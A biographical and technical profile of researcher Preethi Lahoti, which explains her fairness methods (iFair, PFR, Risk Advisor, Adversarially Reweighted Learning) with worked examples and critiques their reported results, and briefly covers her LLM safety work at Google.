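# Preethi Lahoti: from fairness research at the Max Planck Institute to language model safety at Google

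## Education, career and the ideas behind the research

Preethi Lahoti is a computer scientist in Zurich. She works on the safety of large language models, which are AI systems that generate text, at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. Before that she wrote a doctoral thesis on fairness in machine learning at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken, Germany. That field studies how systems that learn from data come to treat some people worse than others, and what their makers can do about it. At Google she has worked on Bard, a chatbot released to the public in 2023, and on Gemini, a later family of models.

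### From software engineering to research

Lahoti earned a B.Tech. in computer science at Osmania University in India, then worked for three years as a software engineer at Microsoft in India. Her work there ranged from data mining to search engine technology, according to her web page, *Preethi Lahoti*. She then moved to Finland for a master's degree in machine learning at Aalto University. She gives no dates for these years, but her first papers came out in 2017. Her entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Preethi Lahoti*, includes two early papers about Twitter that she wrote with Aristides Gionis, one on finding experts on a topic and the other on inferring users' political leanings.

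In the acknowledgments of her thesis, *Operationalizing Fairness for Responsible Machine Learning* (2021), Lahoti credits Gionis with awakening her interest in research and introducing her to the subject of fairness. She also thanks Alessandra Sala, her mentor during an internship at Bell Labs in Dublin, for playing a large part in her decision to do a doctorate.

### Two ideas of fairness in one lending decision

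Suppose a bank wants to predict which loan applicants will default. It trains a classifier, a program that learns from past cases how to sort new ones into categories. The classifier estimates each applicant's risk of default, and the bank lends to everyone whose risk is below 20%. A protected attribute is a personal characteristic, such as race or gender, that should not affect this decision. Deleting the attribute from the data is not enough, because other columns often carry the same information. Lahoti's example is redlining in the United States, where a zip code can stand in for race.

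Group fairness requires some statistic to be equal across protected groups. The simplest statistic is the share of favourable decisions, and researchers call this version statistical parity. If 100 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply to the bank for loans, and it lends to 60% of A and 40% of B, it fails statistical parity.

Another version compares error rates between groups. Suppose 70 people in A would repay and the bank refuses 14 of them, while in B it refuses 15 of the 50 who would repay. Each refusal is a false positive, because the classifier predicted a default that would not have happened. The false-positive rate is 14/70, or 20%, in A and 15/50, or 30%, in B. In *Inducing Group Fairness in LLM-Based Decisions*, Atwood, Lahoti and colleagues (2024) measure such gaps by dividing a group's false-positive rate by that of the majority group. With A as the reference group,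 the ratio here is 1.5, and the ideal is 1. They caution that meeting such a criterion does not make a classifier fair in any general sense.

The choice of statistic matters because a system can pass one test and fail the other. A perfect classifier would refuse nobody who would have repaid, so the false-positive rate would be zero in both groups. But it would lend to 70 people in A and 50 in B, so it would fail statistical parity.

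Individual fairness compares pairs of people instead of groups. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed it in 2012, arguing that two people who are similar with respect to a task should receive similar outcomes. In lending, for example, experts would specify a distance between any two applicants, and the applicants' chances of getting a loan could differ by no more than that distance.

The two ideas can easily conflict. To reach 50 loans in each group, the bank could tighten the cut-off for A to 18% and relax it for B to 22%, assuming each change affects ten people. The lending rates would then be equal, but of two applicants with the same 19% risk, the one in B would get the loan and the one in A would not, which individual fairness forbids. If the bank went back to a single cut-off, it would again treat applicants with equal risk the same way, but the 20-point gap would return.

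The extent of this conflict depends on whether the risk score measures the right thing. Lahoti's thesis discusses the SAT, a test that American colleges use in admissions. Applicants can sit it several times and report only their best score. Repeat attempts and tutoring cost money, so two equally able students may have different scores. If applicants in group B face a similar disadvantage, someone in B with a 21% risk score could be as reliable as someone in A with a 17% score. The separate cut-offs would then treat similar people alike, and much of the conflict would disappear. But somebody has to judge which people are similar, and Lahoti regards getting a usable measure of similarity from human experts as the hardest part of the individual approach.

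Group fairness also has a weakness. The bank could reach statistical parity by choosing its ten extra borrowers in B at random, since the group's average is the same whichever ten it picks.

Fairness papers also need a measure of how well a classifier works, and Lahoti's often use AUC. This is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen applicant who will default a higher risk than a randomly chosen applicant who will repay. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking yields 1. AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off, and a researcher can compute it separately for groups A and B, because a good overall figure can hide a bad one for a smaller group. Lahoti cites a 2018 study of commercial face recognition systems by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. The systems were about 90% accurate overall, but accuracy differed between groups by as much as 34 percentage points and was lowest for dark-skinned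 women.

### The doctorate

Lahoti had two doctoral advisers, Gerhard Weikum at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics and Krishna Gummadi at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS). On its page *Preethi Lahoti*, MPI-SWS describes her as an external student whom it co-advised.

Her thesis opens by arguing that researchers had produced many definitions of fairness and many methods for enforcing them, while the gap between this literature and the needs of practitioners kept growing. Unfairness can enter when someone frames the problem or collects the data, or long afterwards, when a company uses a model on people unlike those in its training data. In one of her examples, which involves no protected attribute, a model that screened chest X-rays for pneumonia did well on data from one hospital and much worse on images from another. For Lahoti, a responsible system had to be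 reliable after release as well as meet a formal definition of fairness, a concern close to what Google later employed her to work on.

The thesis presents four methods. iFair and PFR aim to treat similar people similarly, Risk Advisor predicts when a model already in use is likely to fail, and Adversarially Reweighted Learning tries to improve results for poorly served groups without knowing who belongs to them. The last of these came out of an internship in Mountain View, California, with Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research teams. The paper has eight authors. According to the thesis, Lahoti co-wrote the research proposal, designed the model, and was the main author and only developer. In the summer of 2021 she did a second Google internship with the People + AI Research team in Zurich.

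She submitted the thesis in November 2021 and defended it on 20 May 2022 for the degree of Doctor of Engineering at Saarland University. Kurt Mehlhorn chaired the committee, which also included her two advisers and two outside reviewers, Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas. Hardt was the first author of the 2016 paper that introduced equality of opportunity, the type of group fairness that compares error rates. Barocas had written with Andrew Selbst on discrimination in algorithmic decisions, and the thesis refers newcomers to that work.

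### Bard and Gemini

Lahoti joined Google Research in Zurich as a research scientist in April 2022, before her thesis defence, and within a year she was working on a chatbot.

A large language model raises problems that the bank's classifier does not. The classifier gives one kind of answer, and an auditor can count its errors group by group. If the bank put a language model on its website to talk to customers, people could ask it anything, including how to forge a payslip. Developers respond partly with safety tuning, which means training the model further on examples or ratings so that it avoids harmful answers. They also use red-teaming, in which testers try the payslip question before launch in as many variants as they can, along with other inputs chosen to bring out bad behaviour. Writing enough variants by hand is slow, so Lahoti and three colleagues built AART, a tool that uses a language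 model to generate the test questions. The abstract of the AART paper is on Google Research's page *Preethi Lahoti*.

*Gemini* (Anil, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023), the technical report on Google's first Gemini models, describes the general method for this kind of training. The developers collect prompts that resemble real use, write or gather examples of how the model should answer them, and train the model on those examples. They then collect feedback on several possible answers to the same prompt and use it to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers to guide the next round of training.

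In a February 2023 entry on her web page, Lahoti calls herself "a core contributor for AI safety modeling in Bard". For Gemini, there is also the list of credits in Google's report. The first edition, from December 2023, lists her as a "contributor", defined as someone with a partial involvement in the project. A later edition, which also covers the Gemini app, lists her as a "core contributor", defined as someone with significant impact throughout. The change may be partly due to the wider scope, since the later list includes many people who worked on the app. Both editions list the names within each role in random order. Neither specifies what she did, but when Gemini came out, she pointed readers of her page to the report for "our safety instruction tuning efforts".

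When Lahoti moved from fairness research to chatbot safety, she rejoined some earlier colleagues. *Gemini* names Jilin Chen as its lead for safety. Chen had co-written the paper from Lahoti's Google Brain internship, and she thanks him as a mentor in her thesis. Ed Chi, whom the later edition lists as a co-lead of research for the Gemini app, was also a co-author of the internship paper.

### The move to Google DeepMind

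It is harder to establish when Lahoti joined Google DeepMind. Google created that unit in April 2023 by combining Google Brain with DeepMind, the London laboratory it already owned (Google DeepMind, 2023). Lahoti did not move with the Brain team. A paper of hers from October 2023 still lists Google Research as her employer, as does *FRAPPÉ* (Țifrea, Lahoti and colleagues, 2023), dated 6 December. The programme for a workshop where she was due to speak the same day places her in Google Research's "Responsible AI and Human Centered Technologies Organization" (WiNLP, 2023).

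Four months later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told employees in *Building for our AI future* that the company was moving the Responsible AI teams in Google Research to Google DeepMind to bring them closer to the people who build the models. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported the memo on 18 April 2024. When the paper by Atwood and colleagues appeared in June 2024, it listed all five authors, including Lahoti, at Google DeepMind.

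She therefore changed units between December 2023 and June 2024, very probably because of the April reorganisation. This is an inference, since Pichai names no individual researchers in his memo and mentions that Google had recently moved other responsibility teams to its Trust and Safety department instead. An undated profile in a business directory, The Org's *Preethi Lahoti*, gives her current title as Senior Research Scientist at Google DeepMind. Her own web page still lists the old affiliation, but its latest news item is from December 2023.

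### Stated aims

Lahoti has said little in public about her views beyond her papers. On her page, under the heading "Research Vision", she writes that she hopes machine learning systems will be "reliable, robust, equitable and work for everyone". She describes her research as building methods that detect, prevent and reduce undesirable behaviour, and lists fairness, robustness, trust and safety together as the goals. She thus presents fairness and safety as two standards for the same systems, rather than safety as a replacement for fairness.

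In December 2023, Lahoti was on a panel at Widening NLP, a workshop held in Singapore and online alongside EMNLP, a large conference on language processing. The panel was called "Tackling Misinformation in Generative AI" and included Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant, the head of safety at the AI company Cohere, and Tiancheng Hu, a doctoral student at Cambridge. In an announcement, Lahoti described the subject as "AI Safety and Misinformation in LLMs".

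Neither her page nor her workshop biography mentions catastrophic risk from AI or AI governance, and no interview or public statement by her on either subject has surfaced. The closest remark, in her thesis, is that correcting biased data calls for fairness experts and policy makers as well as engineers. This concerns who should help decide what counts as fair, and is too little to infer a position on AI regulation.

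## Three doctoral methods: similar treatment, expert judgement and failure prediction

In her thesis, Lahoti complains of a gap between fairness research and practice, which comes largely from researchers' assumptions. Methods for individual fairness need a measure of how similar any two people are, and such measures are rarely available. Most fairness methods also assume that the people a classifier is used on after its release will resemble those in its training data. Lahoti wrote three papers on these problems with her advisers, Gummadi and Weikum.

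### iFair: learning what to ignore

Dwork and colleagues left the measure of similarity to experts, who would have to quantify the difference between, say, a loan applicant with a higher income and one with a steadier job. *iFair* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2018) instead uses an algorithm to learn the measure from the data, so experts only have to list the protected attributes.

The paper opens with a real search for a "brand strategist" on Xing, a German job site. The top ten results passed a test of group fairness for gender. But a man with a work-experience score of 139 and an education score of 25 came fifth, while a woman with scores of 123 and 56 came thirtieth. Employers tend to look at the top of a list, so they were less likely to notice her, and the test did not detect this.

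iFair replaces each person's record with a learned representation, a new row of numbers that any later classifier or ranking program can use. It does this with a small set of prototypes, which are invented records that stand for typical people. The experiments used 10, 20 or 30 of them. Each real person becomes a blend of the prototypes, and the nearer a prototype is to the person's record, the larger its share. Since thousands of people have to share a few prototypes, some detail always disappears. The aim is to lose the protected attributes and keep the rest.

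To say which prototypes are near, iFair needs a distance. In its most common form, the distance between the records of persons i and j is

d(xᵢ, xⱼ) = √( Σₙ αₙ (xᵢₙ − xⱼₙ)² )

where n runs over the attributes and αₙ is the weight of attribute n. If the weight on gender is zero, two people who differ only in gender are at distance zero. The algorithm learns these weights together with the prototypes by making the following sum as small as possible:

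L = λ Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − zᵢ‖² + μ Σᵢⱼ ( d(zᵢ, zⱼ) − d(x′ᵢ, x′ⱼ) )²

Here zᵢ is person i's learned representation and x′ᵢ is the original record without the protected attributes. The first term measures how much information the blending loses. The second grows whenever two people are closer together or further apart than their unprotected attributes warrant. For two loan applicants who differ only in gender, the second term favours identical learned representations, while the first favours keeping the difference so that the full record can be recovered. The constants λ and μ weight the two terms.

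Lahoti and colleagues compared iFair with a 2013 method by Richard Zemel and colleagues, which also uses prototypes but optimises for accuracy, statistical parity and individual fairness at once. They trained the same kind of simple classifier on the output of each method, using three datasets. One was COMPAS, a standard test case in fairness research. It contains records of defendants whose risk of reoffending was scored by a commercial tool of the same name, and the task is to predict who will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica published the records as part of a 2016 investigation that called the tool biased against Black people. The other two tasks were to use census data to predict whether an American adult earns more than $50,000, and to predict whether a German borrower is a good credit risk.

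Consistency, the measure of individual fairness, compares the prediction for each person with the predictions for the ten people whose unprotected attributes are most similar. It equals 1 if they always agree. The table shows results with both methods tuned to balance AUC and consistency.

| Dataset (protected attribute) | Measure | Original data | Zemel and colleagues | iFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
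| COMPAS (race) | AUC | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| | Consistency | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Census income (gender) | AUC | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| | Consistency | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| German credit (age) | AUC | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| | Consistency | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

iFair is clearly more consistent than the older method only on the credit data, where its AUC is lower. On the census data, its consistency is 0.01 higher but its AUC is 0.11 lower, which seems too large a loss for so small a gain. The paper describes iFair's usefulness as equal to or better than the older method's. That is true of accuracy, which is 78% for both methods on the census data. But most people in that dataset earn less than $50,000, and even a version of iFair with an AUC of 0.52, close to guessing, was right 76% of the time.

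Consistency has a similar weakness, because a classifier that gives everyone the same answer is perfectly consistent. When the researchers tuned both methods for consistency alone, the methods scored 0.97 or more on all three datasets, with AUCs of 0.51 or 0.52.

iFair can also feed a ranking program, which the older method cannot. On the Xing data it raised consistency from 0.93 to 1.00. However, agreement with the correct order, on a scale where 1 means identical, fell from 1.00 to 0.57. The better news concerns hidden information. The researchers trained a classifier to guess people's protected attributes, and on all five datasets (these four and one of Airbnb hosts) it did much worse with iFair's output than with data from which they had merely deleted the protected column.

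The deeper problem is that iFair takes the unprotected attributes at face value. In a small artificial dataset in her thesis, Lahoti made membership of the protected group depend on an attribute that the classifier could use. iFair reached a consistency of 0.955, yet the two groups' rates of favourable decisions differed by 82 percentage points. A defender of individual fairness could accept this gap if the attribute measured real ability, but if it were a test score that money can raise, iFair would have preserved an advantage that came from money.

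### PFR: asking who is equally deserving

Lahoti acknowledges this limitation of iFair in the thesis, using SAT scores and academic hiring as examples. Successful researchers in programming languages usually have fewer citations than those in machine learning. An experienced recruiter allows for this but would struggle to write it down as a distance.

In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019) therefore ask the recruiter an easier question, whether two people are equally deserving. Their method, PFR, collects the answers in a fairness graph, a network in which each person is a point and a line joins two people whom the experts consider equally deserving. If even this question is too hard, or the experts' prejudices would bias their answers, they can rank each group separately. PFR then joins people from different groups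 who rank at the same level, such as the top tenth of the machine learning researchers and the top tenth of the programming language researchers.

PFR then looks for learned representations that make this sum as small as possible:

(1 − γ) Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² + γ Σᵢⱼ Fᵢⱼ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²

Aᵢⱼ is large if persons i and j have very similar unprotected attributes, and zero if neither is among the other's nearest neighbours. Fᵢⱼ is 1 if a line in the fairness graph joins them and 0 otherwise. The first term penalises distance between people who are close in the data, and the second penalises distance between people the experts have linked. The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets the relative weight of the two terms. At 0 the experts' judgements have no effect, and at 1 the neighbourhoods in the data have none. Putting everyone at the same point would make the sum zero, so a further condition forces the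 points to spread out.

Each number in the learned representation is a weighted sum of the original attributes, so finding the representation is a standard matrix calculation. The same weights also work for new applicants, so experts need to judge only people in the training data, and only some of those.

The first test used artificial data on 1,000 applicants to graduate school. One group's scores on measures such as the SAT were inflated by one standard deviation on average, and its members needed a higher total score than the other group to be equally capable of finishing the degree. PFR produced a higher AUC than the original data did, so fairness and accuracy improved together. This would be expected if the expert judgements were right, and here they were bound to be nearly right because they came from two classifiers, one for each group. Two applicants counted as similar if they had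 about the same predicted chance of success within their groups.

Lahoti and colleagues tested PFR with human judgements on data from 1,993 American communities, where the task is to predict which ones are violent. They gathered safety ratings of one to five stars that current and past residents had left on a website, and linked communities with similar average ratings. PFR was the only method that improved agreement with the residents' view, but it lowered AUC and consistency among communities with similar attributes.

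The paper also reports that PFR brought both the error rates and the share of "violent" predictions close to equality between mostly white communities and the rest. In the data, 35% of the mostly white communities count as violent, against 86% of the others. A classifier that correctly flags 80% of the violent communities in each group and wrongly flags 20% of the peaceful ones has equal error rates, but it flags 41% of the first group and 72% of the second. Only a classifier that cannot distinguish violent from peaceful communities could equalise both measures exactly, so the reported balance must be approximate or must reduce predictive power.

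PFR works fairly well with few judgements. On the artificial data, about 600 of the 360,000 possible pairs were enough for 90% consistency with the fairness graph and an AUC of 0.95. The community data required more. Consistency with the graph was 59% with ratings for a tenth of the training communities and 68% with all the available ratings. PFR needed 30% to 40% of the ratings to come close to the full result.

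The choice of experts is a harder problem than their number. The researchers note that residents tend to think well of their own neighbourhood's safety, which may bias the graph. For COMPAS they used no human judges. Instead, they ranked people within each racial group by the tool's own risk scores and linked those at the same level across groups. The judgements therefore came from the commercial product that ProPublica had accused of bias, although PFR used its scores only to compare people within the same group. Linking equal levels also assumes that the riskiest tenth of one group deserves the same treatment as the riskiest tenth of the other, whatever their actual rates of reoffending. This is close to assuming statistical parity from the start, so PFR unsurprisingly did well on group fairness here. On AUC and individual fairness, it performed about as well as the other methods.

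The paper assumes that the experts broadly agree, and says that without agreement PFR would lose its advantage but do no worse than competing methods. Its experiments vary the number of judgements and the value of γ, but not the amount of disagreement. Averaging can also hide a dispute. If half the residents give a neighbourhood one star and the other half give it five, it gets the same average as a neighbourhood that everyone rates at three, and PFR may treat the two as equals. The mathematics does not determine whether the average, the majority or a particular group of residents should count, so someone has to decide.

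Other researchers took up both approaches. Lahoti's thesis cites Christopher Jung and colleagues, who also collect judgements about pairs and enforce them as constraints, and Anian Ruoss and colleagues, who built on PFR to learn representations with certified guarantees of individual fairness. Several groups returned to Dwork's original idea and tried to learn the distance itself. Lahoti joined one of them for a 2019 workshop paper on COMPAS, which used human supervision. All of this work makes judgements easier to collect or enforce, but leaves open whose judgements to use.

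### Risk Advisor: predicting when a classifier will fail

A bank could use iFair or PFR carefully and still get wrong predictions when it opens branches in another country, where customers may differ from those in its training data. Classifiers output confidence scores, but these can be badly wrong. In one example, a neural network trained to recognise clothing mislabelled an item unlike almost anything in its training data, with a confidence of 0.94.

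*Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2021) introduces Risk Advisor, a second model that predicts a classifier's mistakes. Risk Advisor needs the classifier's training data and predictions, but no access to its inner workings. This is useful to a company that bought its classifier from someone else or can't easily change it.

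Risk Advisor marks each training case that the classifier got wrong, then trains ten models to predict these marks. Each model consists of many small decision trees, and random differences in training make the ten models differ. For a new loan applicant, each model estimates the probability that the classifier will make a mistake.

The average of the ten estimates shows where the classifier fails systematically, usually because it is too simple for the task. For example, a classifier that can only draw a straight line between two categories will misclassify some cases when the true boundary is a circle. The remedy is a more flexible classifier.

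The other two causes of failure are noise and unfamiliarity, and Risk Advisor separates them by comparing the ten models' predictions. It uses entropy, which measures uncertainty about a yes-or-no question on a scale from 0 (certain) to 1 (a coin toss). If all ten models put the chance of a mistake at 50%, each prediction has an entropy of 1. The training data contained many such applicants and the classifier was right on half of them, so the problem is noise. More data of the same kind won't help, and the bank should pass the case to a loan officer. If five models put the chance at 0% and five at 100%, the average is still 50%, but each prediction has an entropy of 0. This disagreement suggests that the training data contained few people like this applicant, and the remedy is to collect more data.

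Risk Advisor computes the entropy of the average estimate and subtracts the average entropy of the ten separate estimates. The difference measures unfamiliarity, and the average entropy of the separate estimates measures noise. An overall risk score adds both to the average probability of a mistake. Both applicants above have a score of 1.5, so the bank would need to see unfamiliarity and noise separately to know what to do.

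To test abstention, the researchers passed the classifier's riskiest cases to an "oracle" that is always right. They scored how well each method chose those cases, from 0 for a random choice to 1 for a perfect one. Risk Advisor came first or tied for first in 25 of 27 combinations of dataset and classifier. For one type of classifier on the census data, it scored 0.74, against 0.51 for the classifier's own uncertainty and 0.41 for Trust Score, a rival method that compares how close a new case is to training cases of the predicted class and of other classes. The margins were small on images. A bank would probably gain less than these scores suggest, because a real loan officer also makes mistakes.

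The results on unfamiliar inputs were more mixed. Lahoti and colleagues trained classifiers on one population and tested them on an equal mix of familiar and unfamiliar cases. When the classifiers were trained on white wine, Risk Advisor identified red wines as unfamiliar with an AUC between 0.81 and 0.91, while a neural network's own confidence scored 0.25, worse than guessing. For law students, with only white students in the training data, Risk Advisor scored between 0.68 and 0.72. But when the training data included only men, its AUCs for identifying women as unfamiliar were between 0.48 and 0.57, close to chance. The paper says that Risk Advisor's AUCs are always above 0.5, but the lowest is 0.48.

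The result was probably poor because a decision tree can't learn from a column that never varies. If everyone in the training data is male, the trees don't use gender, so a woman looks unfamiliar only if her other attributes are unusual. Risk Advisor still predicted the classifiers' mistakes on this dataset well, with AUCs of 0.79 or more. So it can warn a bank that a decision is likely to be wrong, but it may not show that the bank has never lent to anyone like the applicant.

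Collecting more data on the kinds of cases Risk Advisor rates as most unfamiliar can make a model more accurate. A heart disease model trained on American patients was right about 60% of the time on Swiss patients. After the researchers added the most unfamiliar fifth of a reserve set of patients to its training data, accuracy rose to 90%. When they chose patients in other ways, accuracy stalled at around 70%, even with twice as many patients. The gains on data about law students and income were much smaller. The correct answers in this experiment were already on file, but a bank would have to lend to unfamiliar applicants to find out whether they repay. As Lahoti notes elsewhere in her thesis, lenders see defaults only on loans they have granted.

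Risk Advisor also defines a mistake as a prediction that differs from the recorded outcome. If past decisions or arrests were biased and the classifier reproduces them faithfully, there is no error to predict. Fairness graphs can help correct for this bias because experts may link two people whose recorded outcomes differ, but Risk Advisor has no comparable source of information.

### The thesis's outlook

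Lahoti ends the thesis with three directions for research. The first is the conflict between fairness and privacy, since many fairness methods need data on race or gender that privacy rules make unavailable. Her fourth method, Adversarially Reweighted Learning, is a first attempt to get around this conflict.

She also argues that by defining fairness as equalising some statistic, researchers have made it achievable but lost "the valuable human aspect". She wants policy makers and other affected parties to take part throughout a system's development, and offers fairness graphs as an early way to build in their knowledge.

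Finally, she argues that most fairness research deals only with training the model, and that developers should also ask before release, "Is it safe to deploy the model on this population?"

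## Fairness when group membership is unknown: the Google internship paper

A bank has to know which applicants belong to groups A and B to compare its error rates for them. In the United States, banks must lend fairly, but federal rules bar them from requesting an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, with exceptions mainly for testing compliance with fair-lending law. European data protection law also sets stricter conditions for collecting such data.

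*Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* introduces Adversarially Reweighted Learning (ARL), a training method for improving fairness when group membership is unknown. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues presented the paper in 2020 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Lahoti did part of the work during her internship at Google Brain.

### Max-min fairness

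ARL's goal comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how they treat the people who are worst off. Applied to classifiers, this means choosing the classifier h that is most useful to the group s it serves worst:

h* = argmaxₕ minₛ Uₛ(h)

The utility U can be any standard measure of how well a classifier works. Lahoti and colleagues use AUC. Suppose one classifier has an AUC of 0.90 for group A and 0.80 for group B, and another has 0.78 for both. The second is better under a rule that requires equal utility, but the first is better under max-min fairness because its AUC for the worse-off group is higher. The researchers argue that in fields like healthcare it is often unreasonable to close a gap by making results worse for the better-served group.

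AUC within a group is an incomplete measure of utility, though. If the bank's classifier added ten percentage points to the estimated risk of everyone in B, B's AUC would stay the same because the order of applicants within B would not change. But the bank would refuse more of them, because more would exceed the 20% cut-off.

Training a classifier means reducing its loss, a number that grows with its errors. If the bank knew each person's group, it could compute the average loss for each group after every round of training and give more weight to the group with the higher loss. Without group labels, it can't compute those averages.

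In 2018 Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues proposed distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) as a way around this. The bank assumes that every group makes up at least some share of the data, such as 20%, and trains the classifier to reduce its error on the worst-performing set of cases of at least that size. In effect, DRO gives the most weight to the largest errors. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledged that this is risky because a mislabelled case also produces a large error. If the bank's records wrongly show that a reliable customer defaulted, DRO pushes the classifier towards reproducing the mistake.

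### The learner and the adversary

ARL instead looks for errors that follow a pattern. The bank's classifier might overestimate the risk of many reliable applicants in group B, who mostly live in two districts. A simple rule, "lives in one of these districts and repaid", would then pick out many of the errors without mentioning the group. Clerical mistakes are scattered across the data, and no simple rule finds them. Lahoti and colleagues call errors that follow a pattern computationally identifiable. Formally, a set of cases is computationally identifiable if some function in a chosen family returns 1 for every case in the set and 0 for every other case.

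ARL trains two models in turn. The learner is the classifier that the bank wants. The adversary sees each person's unprotected attributes x and the recorded outcome y, and gives the person a score f between 0 and 1, which should be high where the learner tends to fail. The scores determine weights λ, and the two models pull the same sum in opposite directions:

min_θ max_φ Σᵢ λᵢ · ℓ(h_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

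Here ℓ is the learner's loss on person i, θ stands for the learner's adjustable numbers and φ for the adversary's. The adversary tries to make the weighted loss as large as possible, and the learner then adjusts to make it small again. Without a limit on the weights, the adversary could raise the loss forever by scaling them up, so for n people ARL sets

λᵢ = 1 + n · fᵢ / Σⱼ fⱼ

Suppose four people have scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. The scores add up to 1, so the first three people each get a weight of 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4, and the fourth gets 1 + 4 × 0.7 = 3.8. The fourth person's share of the total weight rises from 25% to 47.5%. Because of the 1 in the formula, everyone still counts, and the learner minimises the ordinary average loss plus a second average weighted by the adversary's scores. ARL therefore doesn't pursue the max-min goal alone.

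The bank needs the adversary only during training. It couldn't use the adversary on new applicants anyway, because nobody knows yet whether they will repay.

The adversary has to be simple, because a very flexible one could learn to recognise individual mislabelled cases, and ARL would then have the same problem as DRO. In the experiments, an adversary that only computes a weighted sum of its inputs worked best. One reviewer of the paper asked whether more complex adversaries had failed for this reason (NeurIPS, 2020). Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge the risk, but they don't report how results change as the adversary grows.

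### Results on three datasets

The researchers tested ARL on the COMPAS, Adult and LSAC datasets. Adult is the census data that Lahoti had used for iFair. LSAC, named after the Law School Admission Council, contains the records of 27,479 American law students, and the task is to predict who will pass the bar exam. The researchers removed race and sex before training and used them only in testing, to compute AUC for white and Black men and women. They tuned each method for overall AUC, which doesn't require group labels, and averaged the results of ten runs.

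The table compares ordinary training, ARL, and the better of two versions of DRO. It also includes MinDiff, which uses group labels to reduce differences in error rates.

| Dataset | AUC for | Ordinary training | DRO | MinDiff | ARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | everyone | 0.898 | 0.899 | 0.847 | 0.907 |
| | worst-served group | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.835 | 0.881 |
| | smallest group | 0.875 | 0.933 | 0.863 | 0.942 |
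| LSAC | everyone | 0.813 | 0.709 | 0.826 | 0.823 |
| | worst-served group | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.805 | 0.798 |
| | smallest group | 0.824 | 0.729 | 0.840 | 0.832 |
| COMPAS | everyone | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.730 | 0.743 |
| | worst-served group | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.645 | 0.658 |
| | smallest group | 0.774 | 0.704 | 0.748 | 0.785 |

ARL did best on the Adult dataset, where AUC for Black women, the smallest group, rose from 0.875 to 0.942. That increase is well outside the variation between runs, since the supplement to *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (2020) gives standard deviations of 0.024 and 0.013. Overall AUC also rose, so ARL improved fairness without reducing overall accuracy.

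ARL's gain for the worst-served group on Adult is less certain. Lahoti's thesis reports an AUC of 0.867 for white men under ordinary training, the lowest of any group. The supplement reports 0.879, and only this figure fits the reported average of 0.891 across groups. If 0.879 is correct, Black women were the worst served, at 0.875, and ARL raised the lowest group AUC by 0.006 instead of 0.014.

On LSAC, ARL improved on ordinary training by about 0.01, although the AUC for Black women fell from 0.830 to 0.825. MinDiff beat ARL on all three measures in the table and on the average across groups, so group labels helped on this dataset. On the other two datasets, MinDiff did worse than ordinary training.

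On COMPAS, ARL lowered the worst-served group's AUC from 0.674 to 0.658. Lahoti and colleagues describe this as no notable difference and report an improvement for the smallest group. The figures they give for that group are those of Black women, but white women may be the smallest group. The version of COMPAS used in *One-vs.-One Mitigation of Intersectional Bias* (2020) includes 480 white women and 693 non-white women, though not all the non-white women are Black. White women are the group whose AUC fell to 0.658, so ARL may have made predictions worse for the smallest group.

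ARL beat DRO everywhere, but DRO was a weak baseline on LSAC and COMPAS, where it did much worse than ordinary training. A NeurIPS reviewer asked for a comparison on data that suit DRO. DRO has done better in later work. *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (2025) combines it with a model made of several specialised parts. In that paper, a stronger DRO setting generally improved results for the worst-served group and left overall error fairly stable.

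### Rare outcomes or hidden groups?

The researchers also found that the weights ARL learned on Adult clustered near 1 and near 4. People whom the learner misclassified got high weights, as intended, but so did people it correctly classified as earning more than $50,000. Only 23% of the people in the data earn that much, and the adversary had learned to compensate for their rarity, which Lahoti and colleagues call "an interesting side-effect".

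ARL's use of income labels in setting weights may explain much of its gain on the Adult dataset. The researchers also tried a standard method that uses group labels and weights each person by how rare their group is. This gave the smallest group an AUC of 0.883. Weighting by the rarity of each combination of group and income raised it to 0.932, close to ARL's 0.942.

Experiments in the supplement are consistent with this. An adversary given only race and sex produced an AUC of 0.879 for the smallest group, and one also given the income label produced 0.907. The normal adversary, which is given the label and the unprotected attributes but not race or sex, produced 0.942, so the unprotected attributes do contribute something. None of the four versions tested gives the adversary only the label, which would have shown how much of the improvement comes from balancing high and low earners.

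### Can other data reveal the group?

ARL can only help a group if the other data contains traces of membership. Such traces are usually a source of unfairness, as with zip codes in redlining, and iFair tries to remove them.

Lahoti and colleagues tested whether the groups could be identified by training a simple model to predict race and sex from the remaining attributes and the outcome. Its accuracy for race was 0.90 on Adult, 0.94 on LSAC and 0.61 on COMPAS. For sex it was 0.84 on Adult, 0.58 on LSAC and 0.78 on COMPAS. They conclude that the groups are identifiable in Adult and LSAC but less so in COMPAS, which would explain why ARL helped only on the first two datasets.

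These figures look weaker when compared with always guessing the most common group. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, report that 86% of the people in Adult are white, so always guessing "white" would score 0.86. If the data include only white and Black people, the white share is higher and the model's advantage even smaller. In COMPAS, 66% are non-white and 81% are male, according to *One-vs.-One Mitigation of Intersectional Bias*, so always guessing "non-white" and "male" would score 0.66 and 0.81. The model did worse than both. The samples differ somewhat between papers, so the exact gaps are unreliable.

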